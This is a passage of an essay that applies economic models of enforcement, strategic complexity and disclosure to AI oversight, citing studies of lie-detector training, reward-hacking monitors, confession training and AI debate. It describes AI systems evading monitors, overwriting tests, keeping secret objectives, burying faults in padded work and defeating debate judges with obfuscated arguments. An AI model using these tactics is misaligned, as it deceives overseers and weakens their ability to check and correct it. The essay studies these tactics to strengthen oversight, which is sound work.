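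High fines also become more useful. With a fine of 1,000, the enforcer can charge self-reporters up to 6.3, and violators will report instead of spending 5.3 on hiding. The charge must not be too low, because if it were only 1, any violation worth more than 1 would be profitable.

Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, looks at violators who hide a false item among genuine ones. He argues that taxpayers choose the kinds of cheating that are hardest to find, because the law sets the same penalty for every kind. He proposes adding a penalty equal to a fraction of the legitimate deduction, credit or loss on the same line of the tax return.

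Suppose a taxpayer wants to add a false deduction of $1,000 to a line of a tax return. The tax office would notice it 20% of the time on a line with $2,000 of genuine deductions, but only 2% of the time on a line with $50,000. With a flat penalty of $1,000, the expected penalties are $200 and $20, so the taxpayer uses the larger line. If the penalty also includes a fifth of the line's genuine deductions, the expected penalties become $280 and $220, and most of the larger line's advantage disappears.

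If an overseer rejects an entire code change because of one planted fault, a system that buries the fault in 5,000 lines of sound code loses more than one that puts it in 50. This discourages padding without penalizing every long submission, but it also heavily penalizes an honest mistake in a long piece of work.

### When violations exceed enforcement capacity

Violators also face less risk when there are more of them, even if none of them hides. Suppose 100 agents can each gain 1 by breaking a rule. An automated monitor detects every violation, but reviewers can confirm and punish only ten a week, with a penalty of 5. If all 100 agents violate, each faces a 10% risk and an expected penalty of 0.5, so they continue. If only 20 do, the expected penalty is 2.5, so they stop. Violating is worthwhile only when more than 50 agents do it. The same ten reviews a week can therefore result in universal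 violation or none, depending on how many agents violate at the start.

*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) summarises results on such systems that Kleiman and Beau Kilmer proved in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*. A temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it pushes the system past the tipping point, and more capacity can reduce both violations and total punishment. In the example, reviewers who could handle 25 cases a week would raise the expected penalty to 1.25, enough to stop everyone. After that, capacity for ten cases a week would keep violations at zero, so nobody would be punished.

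Kleiman and Kilmer also show that concentrating enforcement can have the same effect without adding capacity. The ten reviews could go to agents in a fixed, published order. The first ten agents would be sure to face a penalty of 5 if they cut corners, so they would stop. That would free the reviews for the next ten, and so on. Kleiman's report to the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, therefore stresses communicating threats directly and making them credible. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, find that enforcement achieves more before an illegal market has grown than afterwards.

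This kind of overload occurs only when violations use up review capacity, for instance because each alarm needs a follow-up. If reviewers sample items at random, the chance of catching a given faulty item depends on the total number of items, not on how many are faulty.

In Winston Harrington's 1988 model of environmental enforcement, a firm that fails an inspection moves into a group that the regulator inspects more often, and it returns to the ordinary group once an inspection finds it complying. Suppose compliance costs 1 per period, the fine is 2, and the regulator inspects 10% of ordinary firms and 40% of targeted ones each period. Even in the targeted group, the expected fine is only 0.8 per period, less than the cost of complying. But a targeted firm that complies can return to the ordinary group, where violating costs it an expected 0.2 per period. A firm that complies only while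 targeted pays an average of 0.36 per period, compared with 0.8 if it stayed in the targeted group and kept violating.

Firms in this example spend a fifth of their time complying, and the regulator inspects an average of 16% of firms each period. If it spread the same inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 0.32 and nobody would comply. Dari‐Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2024), in *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement*, study a related policy in which regulators reward a strong compliance record and firms may stay out of the regulated activity. The maximal penalty may not be the best in that setting too.

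An overseer that targets past violators can target only the AI systems it has caught, so the systems that hide best stay in the ordinary group, where checks are rarest. If all the agents are copies of one model, one agent's record is also evidence about every other copy, so it probably makes more sense to target kinds of task or kinds of fault than individual agents.

### Penalties as a training signal

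A model in training has no money to spend on hiding, so how well it learns to hide depends instead on whether it produces responses that get past the detector, and on how much training discourages changes to its original behaviour.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested penalties for lying using a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A lie scored 2 points if the detector missed it and −1 if the detector caught it, while a truthful answer scored 1. If every lie had the same chance p of being caught, lying would score 2 − 3p on average, which is less than 1 when p exceeds a third. The detector caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on its threshold, so by this calculation honesty should have scored higher than lying at nearly every setting.

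Yet some of the models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The calculation fails because some lies are harder to detect than others, and training can favour the ones that the detector misses. These models were trained with a method in which they generate their own answers and so can explore. When models learned from fixed pairs of answers instead, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

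Exploring models also stayed honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if training included a strong enough penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour (a KL penalty). A KL penalty can discourage hiding even when the detector notices nothing, but it also discourages useful changes, and it protects honesty only if the starting model is honest.

A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), used a detector that caught 99% of lies and found that undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But an expensive reviewer examines every answer the detector flags, so false alarms raise the cost of checking. A detector trained on the same kind of data and set to catch 90% of lies flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model, while one trained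 on a different dataset flagged up to 14%. For 10,000 honest answers, that means up to 1,400 unnecessary reviews instead of 30.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, come closest to testing Becker's assumption directly. They trained a small model on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests, and penalised it when a monitor flagged cheating. They also simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes give a model no pattern to exploit, so it cannot lower its chance of detection and the penalty works as Becker's argument predicts. Real monitors have consistent blind spots, which the model learned to exploit.

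Penalties worth half the reward for a correct solution did not reduce cheating. Heavier penalties did, but they were more likely to teach evasion. With the harshest penalty, up to twice the reward, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Cheating was less common on easier problems, which fits Nussim and Tabbach's point about honest alternatives. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set.

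Heavy penalties don't always teach a model to hide. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used strong penalties to cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%. Its monitor, which had been trained on attempted shortcuts, including failed ones, remained accurate throughout training. However, the prompts had told the model that shortcuts were allowed, so the penalties may mainly have taught it to ignore that permission, which is probably easier than unlearning a habit it found for itself.

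A model that rarely cheats may still have learned to evade its monitor. When Wong and colleagues used a monitor trained on examples of the same cheating, cheating stayed rare, but in new runs the model's internal activations still shifted in ways that lowered the monitor's scores. Jiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point because they tracked the monitor's accuracy as well as the amount of cheating.

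### Training models to confess

The training counterpart to rewarding self-reports is teaching models to admit faults, which several groups have tried. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave both the original and fine-tuned models long tasks with a second objective, such as sharing a user's location, and told them to keep that objective confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having the objective, while the fine-tuned model almost always admitted it and made false confessions in at most 1% of cases.

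The training's effect mostly disappeared when the model learned to admit errors that somebody else had written into the conversation, or when the admissions matched the correct answer but contradicted what the model apparently believed. An overseer therefore cannot rely on training a model to admit mistakes that it doesn't recognise.

These confessions helped detection but didn't deter the fine-tuned model, which pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before. The researchers point out that the model's incentive to keep the secret may have been weak, since it came only from an instruction, and that objectives acquired in training might be harder to elicit. The model also lost no reward by confessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would keep confessing if it did. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag their own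 covert misbehaviour as it happened, which cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%.

Results are less encouraging when later training rewards only success. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already tended to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles and trained it further, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the most extreme of several further tests, ten runs continued from an identical point halfway through training and ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

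Part of the trouble is that admissions of failure appear only in failed answers, so training that discourages those answers also discourages the admissions. In a small pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this effect raised the disclosure rate by 19 percentage points on average, although larger follow-ups didn't show that it made runs more consistent. When training gave no rule for using a neutral phrase, its use drifted as widely as disclosure did, but when an explicit cue called for the phrase, almost every run used it perfectly. This suggests that an overseer who wants honest reports should reward them directly instead of hoping they survive training for something else.

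The reward needed to make a model admit failure depends on the probability p that the overseer catches cheating. Suppose a model earns 1 for an accepted solution and −2 if it is caught cheating. If it fails to solve a task, its expected reward from cheating is 1 − 3p, so admitting failure must earn more than that. If p is 30%, any reward above 0.1 is enough, and solving the task honestly still earns much more than admitting failure. If p is 10%, the reward must exceed 0.7. If the model hides its cheating so well that p is 1%, the reward must exceed 0.97, and the model gains almost nothing by solving the task instead of giving up. Rewarding admissions therefore works well only if the overseer can still catch a fair share of unconfessed faults.

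## When does complexity help the party being checked?

Violators who put effort into concealment are less likely to be caught. A sender can also make its work harder to understand without hiding anything, and even senders of good work sometimes gain from this. Whether they gain depends largely on what the checker would decide if it understood none of the work.

Economists have studied this question with models in which a sender chooses how complex to make a report and a checker then accepts or rejects what the report describes. In AI oversight, the overseen AI is the sender and the overseer is the checker.

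### Why good and bad senders look alike

In *Complicating to Persuade?*, Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) try to explain the common complaint that certification produces needless complexity, too little scrutiny and too many approvals all at once. One of their examples is the rating agencies that assessed complicated financial products before the 2008 crisis.

In their model, the sender knows whether its product is good or bad. A good product has a natural level of complexity at which describing it takes the sender the least effort, since both simplifying a report and adding layers to it take work. The checker sees how complex the report is and decides how well to understand it. It then forms an imperfect impression of the product's quality and accepts the product if that impression is good enough. Each further bit of understanding takes more effort when the report is complex, so the checker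 settles for understanding less.

In the model, the checker can't infer quality from complexity, because if anyone submits a report, good and bad senders choose the same complexity. Suppose good senders wrote ten-page reports and bad senders wrote fifty-page ones. The checker would accept every ten-page report, so bad senders would write ten pages too. The model assumes that bad senders can match any level of complexity that good senders would be willing to choose.

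Many shared levels could be stable in this way. Perez-Richet and Prady select the one that good senders prefer, because a bad sender that chose a different level would reveal that it is bad. The selected level therefore depends on whether good senders want the checker to understand their reports.

### The checker's default

The checker's default is the decision it would make without checking. Let p be the share of products that are good, A the loss from accepting a bad product and R the loss from rejecting a good one. The default is to approve if (1 − p)A is less than pR, and to reject if it is greater.

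Complexity makes a product harder for the checker to understand, so the checker is less able to tell good products from bad ones. It also makes the checker rely more on its default. If the checker leans towards rejection, it demands an even better impression before it accepts, so both effects hurt a good sender. If it leans towards approval, it becomes less selective, which can help a good sender more than the checker's poorer understanding hurts.

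Perez-Richet and Prady give an example with normal distributions. The checker's impression is a number that averages d for good products and −d for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so a higher d means better understanding. The checker accepts if the impression is above

ln(k)/(2d), where k = (1 − p)A/(pR).

The table assumes that approving a bad product and rejecting a good one are equally serious mistakes. The checker leans towards approval when 80% of products are good, and towards rejection when only 20% are.

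| Understanding (d) | Leans towards approval: good products accepted | Bad products accepted | Leans towards rejection: good products accepted | Bad products accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 38% | 62% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 81% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

If the checker leans towards rejection, a good sender loses heavily whenever understanding falls, so it writes more simply than it naturally would. If the checker leans towards approval, a good sender's chances dip and then recover. Once d is below about 0.83, any further loss of understanding helps it. If the checker cannot do better than that even with a simple report, good senders make their reports more complex than the natural level, and bad senders copy them. (The result also requires that the stakes are high enough for senders to take part, and that simplifying always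 costs something.)

Added complexity always hurts the checker, even though the checker behaves rationally throughout. In the approving case, it makes the wrong decision on 1.7% of products when d is 2 and on 18.6% when d is 0.5, compared with 20% if it accepted everything unread.

The default matters most when adding complexity takes no effort, which is nearly true for a system that can generate text. In that case, a checker that leans towards rejection gets the simplest possible reports, while one that leans towards approval, and whose understanding is limited in the way just described, gets the most complex ones.

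An overseer's default depends partly on the system's record. A reviewer who has approved 200 changes without trouble will expect the next one to be good, and a deadline makes a mistaken rejection more harmful. Perez-Richet and Prady note that a sender's reputation can encourage complexity in this way. A system may therefore start to benefit from padding just when it has earned some trust. The overseer could reject by default, but it would have to commit to refusing work it expects to be good.

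The model also assumes that the checker can see how complex a report is. That is reasonable for length or the number of modules, but less so when the difficulty comes from a well-placed fault. If the checker cannot see complexity, good and bad senders may choose different levels. The checker's default still affects these choices. Bad senders always complicate their reports when the checker leans towards approval, and good senders always simplify theirs when it leans towards rejection.

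### Complex work can be good work

In that model, the sender cannot change the quality of its product. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023), a designer privately chooses both quality and complexity. The designer earns more when the consumer accepts a bad product than when the consumer accepts a good one, and the consumer can learn about quality only imperfectly.

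Suppose the consumer would accept the product without checking it, and the check wrongly rejects 10% of good products. The designer of a good product can only lose from the check, so the designer may add complexity to make the consumer rely on the check less. If instead the consumer would refuse the product without checking it, and the check wrongly passes 10% of bad products, a bad product can be accepted only through the check's error, so its designer may simplify it. A product's complexity is therefore not a reliable sign of its quality.

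Quality also responds to trust. If the consumer expected only good products, it would accept almost anything, and designers would start making bad ones. In equilibrium designers make some of each, and the mix depends on the circumstances:

| Change | Average quality | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer has a worse alternative to accepting | Falls | Rises |
| The designer's interests move closer to the consumer's | Rises | Rises |
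| Competition between designers increases | Rises | Falls |

The second row shows, surprisingly, that a designer finds complexity more attractive when it gains less from bad products. It makes more good products, so the consumer trusts it more and becomes less selective. If an AI system's work becomes more complex, its overseer therefore cannot tell from the complexity alone whether the system has become better aligned or the overseer has become more dependent on it.

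Adding some fully aligned designers to the market changes nothing at first, because the misaligned designers respond by making more bad products. Quality and complexity start to rise only when they are making only bad products.

Competition helps because a consumer who rejects one product may find another designer. An overseer could create similar pressure by making it easy to discard a submission and request another from an independent system, although a second copy of the same model might not be independent.

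These results require checks to be imperfect even for simple products. If simplifying a product let the consumer learn its quality for certain, designers would make only good, simple products. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) provides some evidence from company reporting that complexity can be used either to obscure or to inform. It finds that complexity neither rises nor falls steadily with a firm's performance, and explains this with a model in which managers can use complexity for either purpose.

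### Burying a required disclosure

A disclosure rule can make a sender reveal a damaging fact without ensuring that the reader notices it. Suppose a reader has time to study only two items in a report and will accept the proposal unless they find one particular problem. The sender would omit the problem without the rule, but under the rule can include it along with many irrelevant items, so the reader may still miss it.

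If the reader picks two of N items at random, it finds the problem with probability 2/N. Suppose the sender's payoff falls by 100 if the reader finds the problem, and by 2 for each item the sender writes. The sender does best with ten items, which gives the reader a 20% chance. If each item instead lowers the payoff by 0.02, the sender does best with 100 items, and the reader's chance drops to 2%. As the reduction per item approaches zero, the disclosure rule achieves almost nothing, even though the sender obeys it.

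This strategy also depends on what the reader does by default. If the reader would refuse the proposal unless something in the report persuaded it, the sender would want the reader to find the relevant items and would have no reason to bury them.

Overload can also arise without any single sender intending it. Suppose many senders compete for one reader's attention. As proposals become easier to send, the reader benefits at first from having more choice. Then weaker proposals arrive, and the reader has to spend time sorting them from the good ones. Eventually there are so many weak proposals that sorting isn't worthwhile, and the reader picks at random. Each sender considers only its own chance of getting attention, not the extra sorting it causes. Senders also have less reason to improve their proposals once a good one is no more likely to be picked than a bad one.

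One remedy is to regulate how senders disclose as well as what they disclose. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann find, in a model and an experiment, that requiring precision improves the flow of information and makes naive receivers better off. But a sender can follow such a rule and make the product itself complex instead. For example, a landlord can split one rent into a dozen clearly stated fees.

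Suppose an overseer requires a plain summary of every module in a program, and the system responds by dividing the program into 40 modules. Even if each summary is clear, a reviewer with time to read two learns about only a twentieth of the program. To prevent this, the overseer would have to restrict the program's design, which is harder to do without obstructing programs that need many modules.

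### An experiment with truthful reports

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested whether people complicate reports when they cannot lie. Their 294 participants each played 30 rounds in randomly matched pairs. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, and the receiver had to guess it. The sender earned more if the guess was high, while the receiver earned more if it was accurate.

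The sender chose only the length of the report, from 1 to 20 numbers. The computer filled the report with whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A report of length 1 showed the answer, while with a report of length 20 the receiver had 60 seconds to add up 20 numbers. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the report's length and the receiver's guess.

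In theory, long reports should fool nobody, as Jin and colleagues explain. Suppose senders whose numbers are 1, 2 and 3 all send long reports. A receiver who knows this never guesses above 3 and sometimes guesses lower, so a sender with a 3 does better by sending a short report. Once those senders switch, senders with a 2 have the same reason to do so. Only senders with a 1 are left, and they gain nothing from complexity because receivers know that a long report means the number is 1.

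The participants behaved differently, and more than half of their reports contained more than five numbers. When the secret number was 1 or 2, most senders chose the maximum length, and more than 72% chose at least 15 numbers. Most senders with a 9 or 10 revealed it directly. Senders with numbers in the middle of the range sent long reports about a third of the time, even in the second half of the experiment.

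Senders gained from complexity because receivers guessed too high. Their guesses were on average 1.18 too high when the secret number was 1 and 0.94 too high when it was 2. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than if everyone had followed the theory. Receivers improved somewhat with practice, but senders with low numbers kept using long reports. In similar experiments where senders could withhold the number altogether, repeated feedback eventually led to nearly full disclosure.

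Jin and colleagues consider two explanations for the receivers' mistakes. Naive receivers don't realise that long reports usually hide low numbers. Overconfident receivers may realise this but trust their own arithmetic too much. For example, a receiver who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 should suspect an error, because senders with a 7 seldom write long reports.

After the game, the researchers asked participants for the average secret number behind the longest reports. Only 12.6% gave an answer above the true average of 3.6, which is how the researchers define naivety. The average answer was 2.5, yet the same people's guesses for such reports during the game had averaged 4.2. Of the 160 participants who took a test of four long sums, 33.8% overestimated how many they had got right.

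The researchers then simulated receivers who made arithmetic errors at the rate found in the test. The table shows how far the average guess for long reports was above or below the secret number.

| | Low secret numbers | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Simulated receivers with correct beliefs | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| The same, with 12.6% naive | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
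| Correct beliefs about senders, but overconfident | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| All receivers naive | +0.87 | +0.09 | −0.82 |

Even receivers with correct beliefs guess too high when the number is low, partly because nobody can guess below 1. Complexity can therefore help the party being checked a little even when the receiver is unbiased. The guesses for middle and high numbers are harder to explain without a bias, and overconfidence explains them much better than a small share of naive receivers does.

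The explanation in the last row comes from an earlier version of the paper and fits the guesses about as well as overconfidence does, so the guesses alone can't show which is right. The participants' stated beliefs count against universal naivety, but the researchers asked about them only after the game and didn't pay for accurate answers. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* concludes only that naivety or overconfidence could be responsible.

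If overconfidence is a large part of the problem, warning reviewers that an AI system may pad its work will not be enough, because most of these participants already expected long reports to hide bad news. Reviewers would also need evidence of how often they misread reports. However, the experiment used short sums that a careful person could check exactly, and people reviewing a large program may make different mistakes.

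### Helping readers and charging senders

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that making checks cheaper can make public information less precise. In their model, a sender such as a government addresses a large audience whose members can each pay to verify the truth. When verification becomes cheaper, more people check bold claims, so the sender makes its public message vaguer to discourage checking.

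The argument requires a mass audience, and a sender that must be truthful in any claim the audience can verify but can also attach an unverifiable label. If the sender can only present verifiable evidence or stay silent, the effect could go in either direction. The main result is also weakly supported. In the paper's formula, the sender's loss is smallest when the audience is certain of the truth, however hard verification is. A sender free to choose any message would therefore reveal everything, so the result depends on the extra restrictions, and the paper only sketches a proof for that case.

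A review team deciding on one submission is closer to the single-receiver models that Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast with their own. In those models, a sender may reveal more to make checking unnecessary.

*Curbing Obfuscation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2020) compares helping buyers understand complicated offers with making complexity more expensive for sellers. In the model, buyers never accept an offer they don't understand, so a seller that complicates its offer loses customers. The seller can still gain, because its rival then has some customers to itself and competes less on price.

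Suppose sellers A and B offer the same product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to every buyer. Everyone understands B's offer, but A's offer confuses a share k of buyers. B can earn k by charging those buyers the full price of 1, so it never charges less than k. A can then sell to everyone else at just under k and earn about k(1 − k). If A confused nobody, price competition would drive both sellers' profits to zero.

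A can now choose a level of complexity x. At first, this confuses a share x of buyers and costs A 0.1x.

| | Complexity A chooses | Buyers confused by A |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.45 | 45% |
| Help for buyers halves the effect of complexity | 0.80 | 40% |
| A charge doubles the cost of complexity | 0.40 | 40% |

Both policies reduce confusion by the same amount here, but A responds to the help for buyers by nearly doubling its complexity. Gu and Wenzel show that helping buyers can leave them worse off if the help greatly increases what a seller gains from adding a little complexity. In their model, making complexity more expensive always reduces it.

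The price mechanism probably has no close counterpart in AI oversight, where systems don't usually compete by setting prices. But a system that benefits from confusing its reviewers could likewise offset better review tools by adding complexity. If a tool halves the time needed to read a page and the system doubles the number of pages, the reviewers save no time. A penalty for complexity would discourage this response, though it would also penalize complex work that is honest.

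## Can debate keep the judge's work small?

Debate is an oversight method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In a debate, doubling the work under review should add only one short exchange to what the judge must follow.

Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

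In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow this single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to the choice. If both argue as well as possible, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they left out, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

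In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### A debate about a large code change

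Suppose an AI system has reorganised a payment program in 1,024 small edits and claims that the new version treats every payment exactly as the old one did. A reviewer who spent six minutes on each edit would need about 102 hours. In a debate, one AI system (the defender) argues for the claim and another (the challenger) argues against it.

The defender splits the claim into two smaller ones, that edits 1 to 512 change nothing and that edits 513 to 1,024 change nothing. If the whole claim is false, at least one half must be false. The challenger picks the half it disputes, the defender splits that half again, and so on. After ten choices, a single edit is left. The judge spends six minutes deciding whether this edit changes how the program treats payments, and the verdict settles the debate. With 2,048 edits, the debaters would need one more choice, and the judge would still check one edit.

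Irving and colleagues describe the same halving procedure for long calculations, such as counting the primes below a very large number.

A challenger that picks a sound half loses, because every edit in it will pass the judge's check. In this example, a challenger that knows of one payment the two versions treat differently can avoid that mistake by running the halfway version on the same payment to see which half contains the change. Programmers often track down bugs this way. Many claims can't be tested like this at the halfway point, so the challenger needs another way to locate the error.

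### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits. The *debate query complexity* of a question is the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

Their method treats the work as a circuit, meaning a network of simple steps that each combine two earlier bits into a new one. The defender writes down the result of every step. The challenger then points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one step out of a given number takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of steps. The judge reads that, and then three more bits: the step's result and its two inputs. So the judge never needs more than

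log₂(size) + 3 bits.

| Steps in the work | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 13 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 23 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 33 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 43 |

A system that padded its work from a million steps to a billion would add ten bits to the judge's reading, so volume alone adds almost nothing to the judge's work. The debaters have far more to write and check, but the measure doesn't include their computing time.

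Tangled work takes the judge no more effort to check than tidy work, provided that each step still depends on only two earlier ones. But in real code, a single edit may depend on dozens of decisions made elsewhere, and the judge has to understand them before ruling on it. Debate reduces the number of steps a person checks, but the AI can still make each step harder to check.

The judge can't do much better than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

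Debate could save the judge a lot of time. In the earlier example of 400 items and 100 hours, direct review had a 5% chance of catching a given faulty item. If a debate took the judge fifteen minutes, the same budget would cover every item. The chance of catching a faulty item would then be the chance that the challenger names a faulty step, multiplied by the chance that the judge recognises the fault. If the judge recognises the fault 80% of the time, the result is 80% when the challenger always succeeds and 8% when the challenger succeeds one time in ten.

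The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so the challenger always finds the error. This assumption makes little difference for a circuit with a million steps, since a computer can redo every step. It matters a great deal when the challenger cannot evaluate an argument's steps, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Debates between people

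Researchers at OpenAI had already run into this limit in 2019, using people in place of AI debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges without the debaters' expertise to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes these as small-scale experiments meant to find the limits of debate under the best possible play.

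Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore made each debater set out a few short claims, let the opponent object to them, and continued the debate on only one disputed claim.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In one debate about a floating iceberg, "the iceberg's displacement" could mean the water displaced by the ice alone or by the ice and the trapped air together. The first step of the argument was true only under one meaning, and the second only under the other. When either step was attacked, the debater switched to the meaning that made it true.

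The remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If the copy commits to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate and uses almost none of the judge's time. Nobody can copy a person, so in one version a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds would answer instead. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for their own procedure, in which the defender writes out every step and the challenger points to one. Independent copies that must answer consistently have much the same effect as a written record.)

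A dishonest debater could also stall by returning to the same question again and again, so that the debate never reached a claim simple enough for the judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy called *recursion payments*. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to pursue a branch of the argument. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, that debater chooses the branch. If both would, one of them is picked at random to choose.

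The payment discourages stalling, but it also discourages an honest challenger that cannot locate the error. Suppose a win is worth 1 and each payment is 0.01. In the debate about 1,024 edits, a challenger that knows where the faulty edit is pays at most 0.10 for a nearly certain win. A challenger that knows there is a fault but not where it is would have to guess correctly ten times in a row, which has a one in 1,024 chance of success. It would pay 0.10 for an expected gain of about 0.001.

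### Errors that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often put an honest opponent in this position by giving a long argument for a false conclusion. Both sides know that some step must be wrong, but neither knows which. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and they had no fix when they described it in December 2020.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can prove that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and the honest debater offers such a proof. The dishonest debater insists that the number is prime. It picks some number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which to attack. If it always could, it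 could ask about narrower and narrower ranges until it found a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so failing to find an error means little in one argument and a lot in the other. They were more worried that the same tactic seemed to work for every physics question they were studying.

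One of the 2019 debates shows how this can happen without any cryptography. A researcher argued both sides of whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances must be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. When she returned to the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

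Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for supporting a false conclusion F. Let A be a statement that both debaters think has an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts A and asserts that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then support each assertion with two more, using new statements with even chances, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 assertions is false, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

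### Why the judge can't tell the difference

An honest argument can also have 1,024 steps, all of them true, and the judge then hears nearly the same debate as for a dishonest one. In both cases, the defender says that an error is too unlikely to worry about, and the challenger says that there must be one somewhere but can't point to it. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the honest argument always passes, but the dishonest one also passes 99% of the time. After a pass, a judge who started at even odds would be only 50.2% confident that the argument is honest.

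When the challenger cannot name an error, the judge still has to rule for one side. Ruling for the defender lets false conclusions through, so the debate loses soundness. Ruling for the challenger rejects long arguments that are entirely correct, so the debate loses completeness. Default rejection encouraged simple reports in the models of strategic complexity, but here it would also reject honest work that has no simple version.

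Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that might identify the dishonest arguments. Length doesn't identify them, because honest arguments in their physics debates already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. Asking whether the argument matches how the debater actually reached its belief doesn't help either, because an honest expert who relied on intuition must also construct a different, longer argument for a layperson.

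The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Even if each claim is 99% likely to be true, an argument that needs 30 independent claims has a 74% chance of being sound. If each claim is 96% likely to be true, the chance is 29%.

They also changed the scoring so that debaters earned more for accurate probabilities, because a debater who wins by sounding more certain has a reason to exaggerate. This lets an honest challenger say that each of 1,024 steps is 99.9% likely to be correct, but the judge still can't distinguish 99.9% from 100% by looking at a few of them.

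The honest debater could perhaps argue that the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind, but its reason may be that it has solved many physics problems and senses that this approach gets messy. That kind of experience is hard to turn into steps a judge can check. However, the evidence that the flaws in these arguments are hard to find comes from a modest number of debates in one subject, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them.

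Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it contains many errors.

### The price of writing everything out

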